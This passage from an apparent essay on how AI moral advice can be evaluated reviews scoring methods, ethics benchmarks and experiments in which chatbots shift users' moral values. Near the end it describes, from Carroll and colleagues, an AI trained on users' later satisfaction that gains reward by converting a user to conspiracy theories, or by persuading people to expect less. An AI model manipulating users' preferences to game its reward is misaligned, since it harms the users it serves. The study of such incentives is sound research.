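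In a second experiment with 642 people, 46.3% preferred Appiah's advice when they didn't know who had written each answer, and 53.2% did when they knew. The advice was the same, so some preferences depended on who gave it. Style may matter too. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the way GPT-4 writes. Meincke and colleagues tried to remove differences in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's answers to imitate.

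High ratings also don't mean that advice changes what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

### Why nobody can score "you should tell her"

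Suppose a user discovers that a friend's husband is having an affair and asks an AI system what to do. The system replies, "You should tell her." A Brier score requires an outcome coded 1 or 0, but nothing that happens afterwards can show whether this advice was right. It may have been wrong even if the friend is grateful, because the user had promised the husband to say nothing, or right even if she is furious and ends the friendship, because she was entitled to know.

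If the system had said, "She will thank you within a year," the user could check it, but that is a different claim from the advice. An evaluator who scored that prediction in place of the advice would be assuming that people ought to do whatever others will thank them for. Measuring the value of the advice also requires a moral judgment, since somebody has to decide how much the friend's peace of mind is worth compared with knowing the truth.

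Some moral disagreements are about facts. One person might want to tell the friend, believing she suspects nothing, while another wants to stay silent, believing she already knows and would rather not discuss it. They would agree if they knew what she knew, and an evaluator can score a forecast of what she knows like any other forecast.

Other disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the same facts. Moral realists think some moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone believes or wants. If whether to tell her is one of those questions, "you should tell her" is either true or false, but no instrument can show which.

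Anti-realists deny that moral questions have answers of this kind. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts but never do, because there are none. Expressivists think that "you should tell her" expresses an attitude, much as "do tell her!" would. Relativists accept that the claim can be true, but only by the standards of some person or society. A realist can also think that this question has no single right answer, perhaps because honesty and kindness are evenly balanced.

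An evaluator has no outcome to check moral advice against, whether the right answer is unknown or doesn't exist. But which case holds affects what a substitute, such as the agreed view of a panel of ethicists, would mean. If there is a right answer, the panel's view is like an untested thermometer. It might be accurate, but its error is unknown. If there is no right answer, the panel's view can't be accurate or inaccurate, and the evaluator must say what else makes advice good. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible, which philosophers dispute.

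### Probabilities for moral claims

An adviser might try to avoid a flat verdict by saying there is a 70% chance that telling the friend is right. A realist would read this as a degree of belief in a claim that is either true or false. A relativist can read it as uncertainty about what the relevant standards imply. For an expressivist, it is less clear what the number is a probability of, though it might describe how firmly someone holds an attitude. An error theorist, who holds that all such moral claims are false, would change the number to 0%.

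Calibration would require 70% of such claims to be true. Suppose an adviser gives a probability of 70% to each of 100 moral claims. An evaluator can calculate a Brier score only after deciding which of them are true:

| Evaluator | Claims the evaluator thinks true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Shares most of the adviser's moral views | 70 | 0.21 |
| Thinks that only consequences matter | 40 | 0.33 |
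| Error theorist | 0 | 0.49 |

The adviser's answers are the same in every row, so the score measures only how far the evaluator agrees with them. A survey can find out what a society approves of, but it would count as a check on the moral claim only for people who already accept relativism. Some versions of relativism also refer to the standards people would hold after ideal reflection, which no survey can record.

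An evaluator can still check whether the probabilities are consistent with one another, and peer prediction can reward people for reporting their moral beliefs honestly, but neither method shows that a belief is well founded.

### Agreement with experts or the public

When there is no agreed right answer, researchers most often use other people's judgment instead. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 studies of language models' moral abilities and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the views of experts or of people recruited online. Such comparisons make most sense where nearly everyone agrees. If a system advised poisoning the husband, any panel would object without first having to settle the nature of morality. One reason to use ethicists' views on harder questions is that they have had more time than most users to consider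 the objections.

Snoswell and colleagues reply that on most complex moral questions reasonable people disagree, and that different ways of combining their views give different answers. The combined view can even contradict itself. Suppose three panellists accept that the user should keep a promise of silence only if the user gave it freely and silence won't harm the friend:

| Panellist | Freely given? | Harmless? | Keep the promise? |
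|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each panellist is consistent, but most accept each condition and most reject the conclusion that follows from them. An adviser that agreed with the majority on both conditions and reasoned correctly would be scored as wrong on the conclusion. Scoring advice by its agreement with the majority can also reward bad morals. Advice against slavery would have scored poorly where most people accepted slavery.

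Defenders of the method can record the spread of opinion, as with a panel of doctors, and use a survey to check a forecast such as "About 60% of ethicists would tell her." An evaluator can also accept any verdict within the range of reasonable opinion and penalise only those outside it. Only 10 of the 69 studies assessed whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense. Somebody still has to decide where the range ends, but that is easier than choosing one right answer within it.

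Keeping the spread of answers would also show whether a model is overconfident. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, describes a study in which language models chose between patients who needed the same donated kidney. The models prioritized different attributes than people did and showed much less indecision. An evaluator who recorded only the majority's choice would miss the difference in indecision.

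Models that agree with people on familiar moral cases may not agree with them on new ones. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. They found that models' ratings then matched people's less closely, though the size of the drop varied between models.

### What the user would endorse after reflection

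Another approach judges advice by the user's own values. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) discusses proposals for a moral assistant that takes its principles from the user and recommends the action that fits them best. A better version would predict what the user would endorse after learning the facts and hearing the best arguments on each side. This leaves the decision to the user, who has to live with it, and allows that their first reaction may be mistaken.

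People's habits can differ from what they endorse on reflection. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people for signs that they used AI as an authority on subjective personal questions. Many participants hadn't realised they did this and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis.

The main objection is that a cruel person might still endorse cruelty after reflection. Galatolo and colleagues warn that an assistant limited to the user's own principles could become an echo chamber. A developer can rule out some principles, but choosing which ones means taking a moral position, which this approach was supposed to avoid. Also, no one can observe ideal reflection, and the same person might reach different conclusions after hearing the arguments in a different order.

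Actual reflection is easier to test. The adviser could record a probability that, a month from now and after reading the best case for each side, the user will approve of telling the friend. If the user doesn't see the forecast, and other people write the two cases, an evaluator can give the forecast an ordinary Brier score. A good score over many users would show that the adviser understands them, though not that they are right. For a personal dilemma with several reasonable answers, such an adviser may be what the user needs.

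### Coherence across similar cases

If an adviser tells one user to reveal an affair and another in the same situation to stay silent, at least one answer is wrong unless both choices are acceptable. An evaluator can detect this inconsistency without knowing the right answer, just as logical checks can reveal inconsistent forecasts of extinction. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* calls consistency an uncontroversial requirement for moral advice.

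The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks coherence matters most when a system meets situations unlike those in its training, because people can predict what a coherent adviser will do there. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes a test built on 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that differ in one feature, such as the number of people an action would help. Researchers paired each version with 30 unrelated statements and had models choose between the two statements in each pair 20 times. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose a version more often as the feature increases. The best models met this standard in 70% to 80% of cases, and a model without the usual later training did so in 10%.

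Some of the failures may be noise. If a model's true rate of choosing a statement rose from 50% to 60% between two versions, the rate measured from 20 choices per pair would still fall about a fifth of the time.

A fanatic can also be perfectly coherent. Deciding which cases are similar is partly a moral judgment, since someone who gives different advice about a wife's affair and a husband's may believe that the difference matters. Lazar would reply that coherence is only one requirement, alongside conclusions within a reasonable range and good arguments for them. Evaluators can also start by testing whether advice changes with details that hardly anyone thinks relevant. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

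### The quality of the reasons

People who disagree about a verdict can often agree that an argument for it is bad, because it overlooks someone the decision affects, relies on a false claim or contradicts itself. Grading reasons therefore seems the most promising way to assess advice on questions with several defensible answers. But graders may prefer reasons that support their own views, and a system can give good reasons that played no part in its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found that 27 of their 69 studies assessed the quality of reasoning, but none examined whether the stated reasons had produced the verdict.

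Galatolo and colleagues reduce the graders' influence by fixing the moral premise. Their benchmark, AMAeval, divides moral reasoning into two steps. In one example, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor's help to die. The model starts from the value of sanctity and derives a rule for this situation, that the doctor should uphold life. It then works out whether helping the patient would break the rule. Helping would break it, but that doesn't make helping wrong, because a rule derived from another value, such as care, might favour it. People who disagree about assisted dying can therefore agree about whether the reasoning is sound.

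Graders drawn from a pool of eight people, all graduate students or above, agreed fairly well with one another (0.68 and 0.70 for the two steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The benchmark tests whether models can judge and produce such reasoning. The best open model tested, Qwen 2.5-32B, scored 62.2 out of 100. Nearly all the models did worse at deriving a rule from a value than at applying one.

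The scores for reasoning that the models wrote themselves are less trustworthy, because Galatolo and colleagues used a small AI model to grade it. On human-graded test cases, this grader was right about each step 75% of the time. If its mistakes were equally common on good and bad reasoning, a perfect model would score 75%. Yet Gemma 3 12B scored 98% on applying rules, which suggests that the grader was too lenient or was judging easier material than the test cases.

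### MoReBench and its critics

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *MoReBench*, a larger test in which models can reach any defensible conclusion. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 scenarios. About half the scenarios are everyday dilemmas, and the rest are decisions that an AI system might face on its own. Each criterion has a weight, from −3 for a seriously harmful feature to +3 for an essential one. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score reflects the weighted share that the answer gets right.

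The models did best at avoiding harmful recommendations, meeting 81.1% of the criteria for this on average. They met only 47.9% of the criteria for logical process, which includes weighing one consideration against another. In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that relying on a tutor could weaken students' own thinking and therefore their tournament results. These figures are for the models' intermediate reasoning, or summaries of it, not their final answers. The scores were almost uncorrelated with results on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

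Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the criteria favour one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a strong argument for a randomly chosen conclusion and another group wrote one for the alternative. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). But this test can't detect the most likely kind of bias. If the criteria strongly favoured telling the truth in one dilemma and keeping a promise in the next, each group would have argued for the favoured side about half the time, and the averages would still have matched. A better test would compare the gap between the two sides' scores within each dilemma with the gap between two experts arguing for the same conclusion.

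Zhu and Lazar question the benchmark's pessimistic results. They asked models to write marking criteria, as the philosophers had done. Three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, although the same models' ordinary answers scored only about 70. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After AI models rewrote these criteria in more general terms, the average score for ordinary answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

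This shows that the models could list many considerations that their answers had left out, but is weaker evidence that they reason well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listing considerations evidently takes less skill than weighing them. More general criteria are also easier to meet, and the rewritten test distinguishes less between models, with the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the small Gemma 3 4B falling from 3.3 points to 1.2.

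Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody knows whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person would get. The closest thing to a human baseline is the experts' own arguments, which averaged 0.53 and 0.55. These averages look lower than the models' scores for ordinary answers, but the experts' arguments were only about 500 words long, and the experts had to defend an assigned conclusion. The printed formula for the benchmark's score also doesn't match its description, so the two sets of numbers may not be on the same scale.

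Every scenario in these benchmarks is also a short text that someone has already reduced to its morally important features. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant detail to 12 cases, and the models did worse relative to people than they had before. But Lazar reports that in a later test with 1,000 cases, irrelevant material hardly affected which moral features the models picked out.

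### Testing for moral competence

In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for more demanding tests. It distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. A model shows moral performance if it produces appropriate answers, and moral competence if it produces them because of the considerations that matter morally. A user might not care about the difference while the answers are good, but the researchers think competence is probably the best evidence that the answers will stay good in unfamiliar situations.

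Models have probably been trained on the standard moral dilemmas and discussions of them, so the roadmap calls for new cases designed to mislead a model that is only predicting what people want to hear. Testers should also present each case in several formats, since some models have given one answer when choosing from a list and the opposite answer when replying freely. Testers should then change one detail at a time to check whether the model's answer changes only when the detail is morally relevant. For example, lying to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.

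Peirce's measure of skill for tornado forecasts would suit this last kind of test. Suppose testers make 50 changes that should reverse a verdict and 50 that shouldn't affect it. A model that reverses its verdict after 40 of the relevant changes and 15 of the irrelevant ones scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Testers would have to agree on which changes are relevant, so the method would work best on questions people disagree about least. To account for differences between cultures, the researchers suggest a global effort to develop local tests.

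May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Lazar thinks they probably already reason about morality better than the median person. Both could be right, because a system can produce better arguments than most people without those arguments determining its verdicts. Tests that change one detail at a time are useful because they can show what the verdicts depend on.

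### A dying parent's treatment

Most moral advice also contains claims that an evaluator can score in the ordinary way. Imagine a woman whose 84-year-old father has heart failure and pneumonia. He is unconscious, and the doctors ask her whether to put him on a ventilator. Years ago he said that he never wanted machines to keep him alive. Her brother wants the doctors to try everything. She asks an AI system, which gives this advice (the numbers are invented):

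| Part of the advice | What could check it |
|---|---|
| "With a ventilator, he has a 25% chance of leaving hospital alive." | Results for many similar patients on ventilators |
| "Without one, he has a 5% chance." | Results for many similar patients without ventilators |
| "The law lets you refuse on his behalf." | The law and his documents, today |
| "There is an 80% chance that he would refuse." | His own answer, which he can't give |
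| "Your brother will probably accept your decision." | The brother, later |
| "Your father's wishes matter more than your brother's." | No observation |
| "You should refuse the ventilator." | No observation |

The survival forecasts are the easiest to score. But as with the school closures, the difference between the forecasts with and without a ventilator may not be the effect of the treatment, because doctors may mostly use ventilators for stronger patients. To test predictions of what patients would want, researchers could ask people who can still speak for themselves and compare their answers with the system's guesses. That would show how accurate the system usually is, but not whether it is right about this patient.

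Suppose the ventilator really would raise her father's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Under the cost-loss rule for policies, it is worthwhile if its burden on him is less than a fifth of what surviving would be worth to him. But she can't look up these amounts the way a grower can look up the price of running sprinklers. They depend on what her father valued, and perhaps on what he ought to have valued.

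The system can leave the choice of these values to her. It could say, "If he would have accepted this treatment for an extra one-in-five chance of surviving, choose the ventilator. If not, refuse it." An evaluator can check that this advice follows from the forecasts without knowing whether he would have accepted the treatment.

The claim that the father's wishes matter more than her brother's requires a different kind of test. An evaluator could rewrite the case so that the father had asked for every possible treatment. If the system still recommended refusing treatment, his wishes can't have been the reason, even if the system had cited them. The evaluator could also test for flattery by presenting the original case as if the brother were asking, as with the two sides of a quarrel.

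Researchers could ask the daughter a year later whether she regretted her decision. Her answer would help them score a forecast of regret, but it wouldn't show whether she had decided rightly, because people sometimes regret doing the right thing, especially after a death. Two doctors could accept every forecast in the table and agree about what her father had said, yet disagree about whether a wish he expressed in good health should still decide the matter. More accurate forecasts can't settle this disagreement, but the system can tell her what the doctors disagree about, and an evaluator can check whether it did.

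## Advice that changes what the user values

The dying father in the last example had refused machines years before he fell ill, and as a patient he might have felt differently. The measures of value used for weather forecasts don't allow for such a change, because they take the user's costs and losses as given and measure only how well the forecast serves that user. But advice about what to care about can change the losses.

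Suppose a flood has a 10% chance of reaching a family's cellar this winter. Moving the contents costs $300, and losing them would be as bad as losing $5,000, mostly because of old letters and photographs. The family's cost-loss ratio is 0.06, which is below the probability of a flood, so they should pay. An AI adviser gives them the correct probability but also persuades them that possessions matter less than they think. The loss now seems only as bad as losing $1,500, which raises the ratio to 0.20, so they leave everything where it is. On average, the adviser has left them $300 − $150 = $150 better off by their new standard but $500 − $300 = $200 worse off by their old one.

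### A career judged by two sets of values

Sometimes following the advice is what changes the user's values. Imagine a solicitor who asks an AI system whether to leave her firm and teach in a primary school. She cares about income and standing now, but after three years of teaching she would care more about her pupils. The table shows how good each life is for her, out of 100:

| | By her values today | By her values as a teacher |
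|---|---|---|
| Stay at the firm | 70 | 40 |
| Become a teacher | 50 | 80 |

Advice to teach is worth −20 by her present values and +40 by her later ones. She would be glad if she followed it, but if staying left her values as they are, she would be glad to have stayed too. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that people's own judgment can't settle life-changing decisions like this, because they might be happy either way. An adviser that asked its users afterwards whether they were glad could claim success whichever option it had recommended.

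A randomised trial wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose a lottery decided which of many such solicitors were advised to teach, and everyone who got the advice followed it. The teachers would rate their lives at 80 and the remaining solicitors would rate theirs at 70, so the measured value of the advice would be +10. Neither set of values gives that figure, because each group would be rating its own life by its own values.

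Philosophers call such choices transformative. Following L. A. Paul, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) adds that people can't fully anticipate these changes, which limits how well they can plan. The solicitor can't find out that she would rate teaching at 80 just by imagining a classroom. An AI system might forecast that rating quite well from the reports of other solicitors who became teachers, but a better forecast wouldn't settle which column she should use.

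### Lasting changes after short conversations

People's moral judgments shift even when nobody advises them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some considered fewer facts about the patients as the study went on, which may have been due to reflection or to boredom after 60 comparisons a session. An experiment on AI advice therefore needs a control group that gets no advice, to separate the effect of the advice from changes that would have happened anyway.

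Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One was a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations it tried to change their judgment of the act, arguing for leniency if they had rated it above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. In the other four it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again two weeks later:

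| Average rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report effects of 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations immediately after the conversations and 1.04 to about 2 standard deviations two weeks later. They say the effects grew stronger, but the ratings did not change significantly between the second and third measurements.

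Regression to the mean could explain part of the shift. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, and people who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one. The chatbot always pushed in the same direction as this drift. The neutral chats followed a mixture of high and low ratings, so the drift would mostly cancel out in their average. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Their design can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about an act for five minutes, because participants in the neutral chats talked about something else.

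Participants found both kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers also conclude from this that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That is weak evidence, because people can notice such an attempt and still like whoever makes it. "Core moral values" may also be too strong a term for what changed. The researchers chose acts that people find moderately immoral, and after two weeks the chatbot had no clear overall effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved.

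### Chatbots with a moral outlook

In a larger study, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and another to reason from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

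In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act would produce the better overall result, and in the other ten it would not. Suppose someone rejects the act in 60% of the first ten and 90% of the other ten. The difference, 0.30, measures how far outcomes guide them. Dividing 0.60 by 0.70 (1 − 0.30) gives 0.86, which measures how strongly they reject harm when outcomes don't guide them. This is Peirce's calculation for Finley's tornado forecasts, with "rejects the act" in place of "forecasts a tornado".

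Immediately after the conversations, the group that talked to the rule-based version scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rejecting harm than the other group. The group that talked to the outcome-based version scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on attention to outcomes. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, although the first gap fell by about two-fifths. The follow-up also reused the dilemmas that participants had discussed, so some may have remembered their answers without changing their general outlook.

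A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, ranging from abortion rights and gun restrictions to compulsory vaccination. The rule-based chatbot strengthened participants' rejection of harm, which was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no such indirect effect on any of them. Lyu and colleagues think people with a stronger aversion to breaking moral rules prefer to leave existing policies alone. But the experiment randomly assigned chatbots, not moral outlooks, so it can't prove that the change in outlook caused the change in policy views. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, so it's unclear how long the effect lasts.

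### Deferring to advice or weighing its reasons

A user can adopt a moral view because the adviser's reasons seem good, or simply because the adviser recommends it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) call the second case "deference" in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, and consider it worse because people who defer don't develop their own moral understanding. They ran three experiments in the UK to find out which of the two happens when people follow moral advice from AI.

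In the first study, 189 people considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their answers.

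In the second experiment, 490 people first tried a chatbot that gave either useful or absurd advice. The absurd one suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant as a way to deal with colleagues who weren't doing their share. Participants rated its advice 71 points lower on a 100-point scale, but the two chatbots were about equally persuasive when both later gave sensible advice about a moral dilemma.

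In the third experiment, all 663 participants received advice to choose the selfish option, with either plausible reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons (for example, that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated). Answers became 6.9 points more selfish when the advice gave no reasons and 6.9 points less selfish when the reasons were absurd. Plausible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none, so Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough unless something in it is obviously wrong.

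The evidence for deference is good, but it doesn't show that reasons add nothing. The published averages imply that advice with plausible reasons moved answers by about 9.9 points, 2.9 more than advice with none, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −1 to 7. The reasons were also rather obvious, such as that an extra $100 would be useful to a seller. People might respond more to a consideration they hadn't thought of. Landes and colleagues didn't test whether the changes lasted, and neither study with a two-week follow-up compared advice with and without reasons, so nobody yet knows whether the lasting changes came from deference or from reasons.

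### Which values should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight goals developers could give an AI system whose users' preferences may change. It finds that each goal either encourages influence that users may not want or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

The user's earlier preferences, by which the solicitor should stay, can be the product of bad circumstances, so they are a less safe standard than they seem. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have come to want only what they think they can have. A woman whose family and teachers have always steered her away from engineering may sincerely say that it doesn't interest her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take such preferences at face value. An adviser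 that served only her earlier preferences would steer her away from engineering too. Carroll and colleagues raise a different objection, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, using the example of a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An adviser that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Judging advice by the user's later preferences allows for growth. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used later preferences to decide when a government may nudge people, or influence their choices without removing any options. Roughly, a nudge is acceptable if people would judge afterwards, with full information and clear thinking, that it had left them better off. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes a person who wants to remain childless but would love an adopted child.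 If the government nudged this person into adopting, they would be glad of it, so the nudge would pass even though it had replaced their aims instead of serving them.

Training an AI system on users' later satisfaction gives it an incentive to do the same. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man dislikes conspiracy theories but would enjoy them once converted. The first attempt to convert him scores −100 and every later one scores +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. Later preferences can also be adaptive, in that someone whose options shrink after bad advice may stop wanting what they lost and report being content.

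A cautious adviser could require the user's approval both before and after their values change. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which every set of preferences the user could come to have must rate the result of the advice at least as highly as the result of having no adviser. Advice to teach fails this rule if the solicitor would otherwise have stayed in her job, because her present values rate teaching lower. The rule would allow help with a problem such as panic attacks if the patient wanted it throughout. But when the possible preferences disagree, the rule often allows the adviser only to do nothing.

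Informed reflection can correct mistakes about facts, such as a belief that teachers earn half their actual salary. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls it only a partial solution, because a person's informed preferences can change too. A fully informed solicitor might prefer to stay at her firm, but if she taught for three years, she might come to prefer teaching while still fully informed.

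Somebody also has to decide which habits of thought reflection should correct. Pettigrew describes a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and refuses to raise it to £200 because they care much less about their life in old age than about their life now. Some theorists consider this preference irrational and would correct it before asking what the worker wants, while others would leave it alone.

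The last candidate is a standard of welfare that doesn't depend on what the user wants, perhaps one that counts health, friendship and freedom. Paul and Sunstein think welfare might settle cases in which people would be happy either way, although such different goods are hard to compare. Under this standard, someone who is content in terrible conditions still counts as badly off. But an adviser using it could recommend a life that the user rejects both before and after living it, and whoever chose the goods would have overruled the user's values with their own.

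A compromise is to combine the user's own standards. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. His proposal is a weighted average of what the past, present and future selves want. If the solicitor's later self has weight *w* and her present self has 1 − *w*, teaching is better when

40*w* > 20(1 − *w*),

or when *w* is above one third. The average requires a common scale, however. If the teacher's feelings deserve twice as many points as the table gives them, the threshold drops to one fifth. A project summary from the University of Bristol compares the method to averaging climate scientists' estimates of future sea level. Those scientists are all estimating the same quantity, and the sea will eventually show who was closest. Nothing similar will show how much weight the teacher deserved.

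An evaluator can use both standards and report the value of the advice as −20 by the earlier values and +40 by the later ones. The two figures give the solicitor more information than any average of them would.

### Whose losses count?

Comparing value across people requires the same choice of weights. Suppose a developer has two versions of an AI system that gives flood warnings to a rich district and a poor one. Perfect warnings would save the rich district $10 million a year and the poor one $1 million.

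| | Rich district | Poor district | Total saved | Average share of possible savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 30% ($3.0 million) | 10% ($0.1 million) | $3.1 million | 20% |
| Version B | 20% ($2.0 million) | 70% ($0.7 million) | $2.7 million | 45% |

Version A saves more money, and version B has the higher average relative economic value. Neither measure is neutral, because total savings weights every dollar equally while the average weights every district equally. Version B saves the poor district an extra $0.6 million and costs the rich district $1 million, so it is better for anyone who thinks a dollar saved in the poor district matters at least 1.67 times as much as one saved in the rich district.

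Flood data can't determine that number, because it depends on how much people think poverty should count. As with proper scores, a developer who publishes a single figure has chosen the weights, perhaps without noticing. Publishing the two districts' results separately, along with the weight at which the ranking changes, would let readers make the moral choice themselves.

Measures of an adviser's value usually leave out people who never use it. If a chatbot persuades a manager that promoting a relative isn't so bad, the manager may be pleased with the advice, but the colleague who deserved the promotion won't be counted in any average over users. The same goes for people affected by policies that users vote against after talking to a chatbot.

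Carroll and colleagues compare combining one person's preferences over time with combining different people's preferences. But they add that an AI system can influence the preferences it is supposed to serve. The developer of the flood system could raise satisfaction in the poor district by improving the warnings or by persuading residents to expect less. A survey of user satisfaction might not show which had happened.

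### Teachers, friends and what can be measured

Parents, teachers and friends also change people's values, and we don't expect a teacher to prove that a pupil's younger self would have approved. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately encourage fairness and tolerance, and that health campaigns try to change people's wish to smoke. Carroll and colleagues note that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count. These are good arguments against a rule that AI systems should never influence values, since that rule would forbid a tutor that gets children to enjoy reading.

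The influence of AI could still be more worrying than a friend's. Most people have several friends and teachers who disagree with one another, whereas one company's system can push hundreds of millions of users in the same direction. State schools and broadcasters have had a similar reach, but outsiders can at least read the syllabus or watch the programme. Teng and colleagues suggest that the effects of AI may also last longer, because in earlier research people stopped conforming to others' opinions within about three days. The comparison is weak because that research wasn't about five-minute arguments and their own experiment had no human persuader.

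Even without agreement on whose values count, an evaluator can measure how a change in a user's values came about, though not whether the new values are better. Researchers could tell some users beforehand that the adviser will argue for a particular value, then see whether they still want the conversation and whether it still changes their minds. Telling them only that the adviser is an AI may make little difference. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) paid people more for reporting higher rolls of a die that nobody else could see. Advice to lie increased lying, whether or not participants knew if a person or an AI had written it. Users also have to take in what they are told. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, only 41% of 1,851 participants could identify afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was.

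A second test is reversibility. When a decision may change what the user values, an evaluator can check whether the adviser suggests reversible options. The solicitor, for example, could take a year's leave to teach instead of resigning. Researchers can also test whether people's judgments return to where they started after some time without the adviser. The moral experiments followed people for only two weeks, which is short compared with a career.

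The third test is whether the change lasts after the person hears the opposing case. Suppose a chatbot lowers someone's rating of an act from 7.5 to 6.5, and an equally capable one that argues the other way brings it back to 7.3. Only a fifth of the change remains. Another group should hear the two sides in the opposite order. If people end up agreeing with whichever chatbot spoke last, neither conversation has given them a settled view. A third group that hears neither side would show how much ratings shift without either argument. None of the experiments on moral advice described here included such a test, although adding one would take little work.
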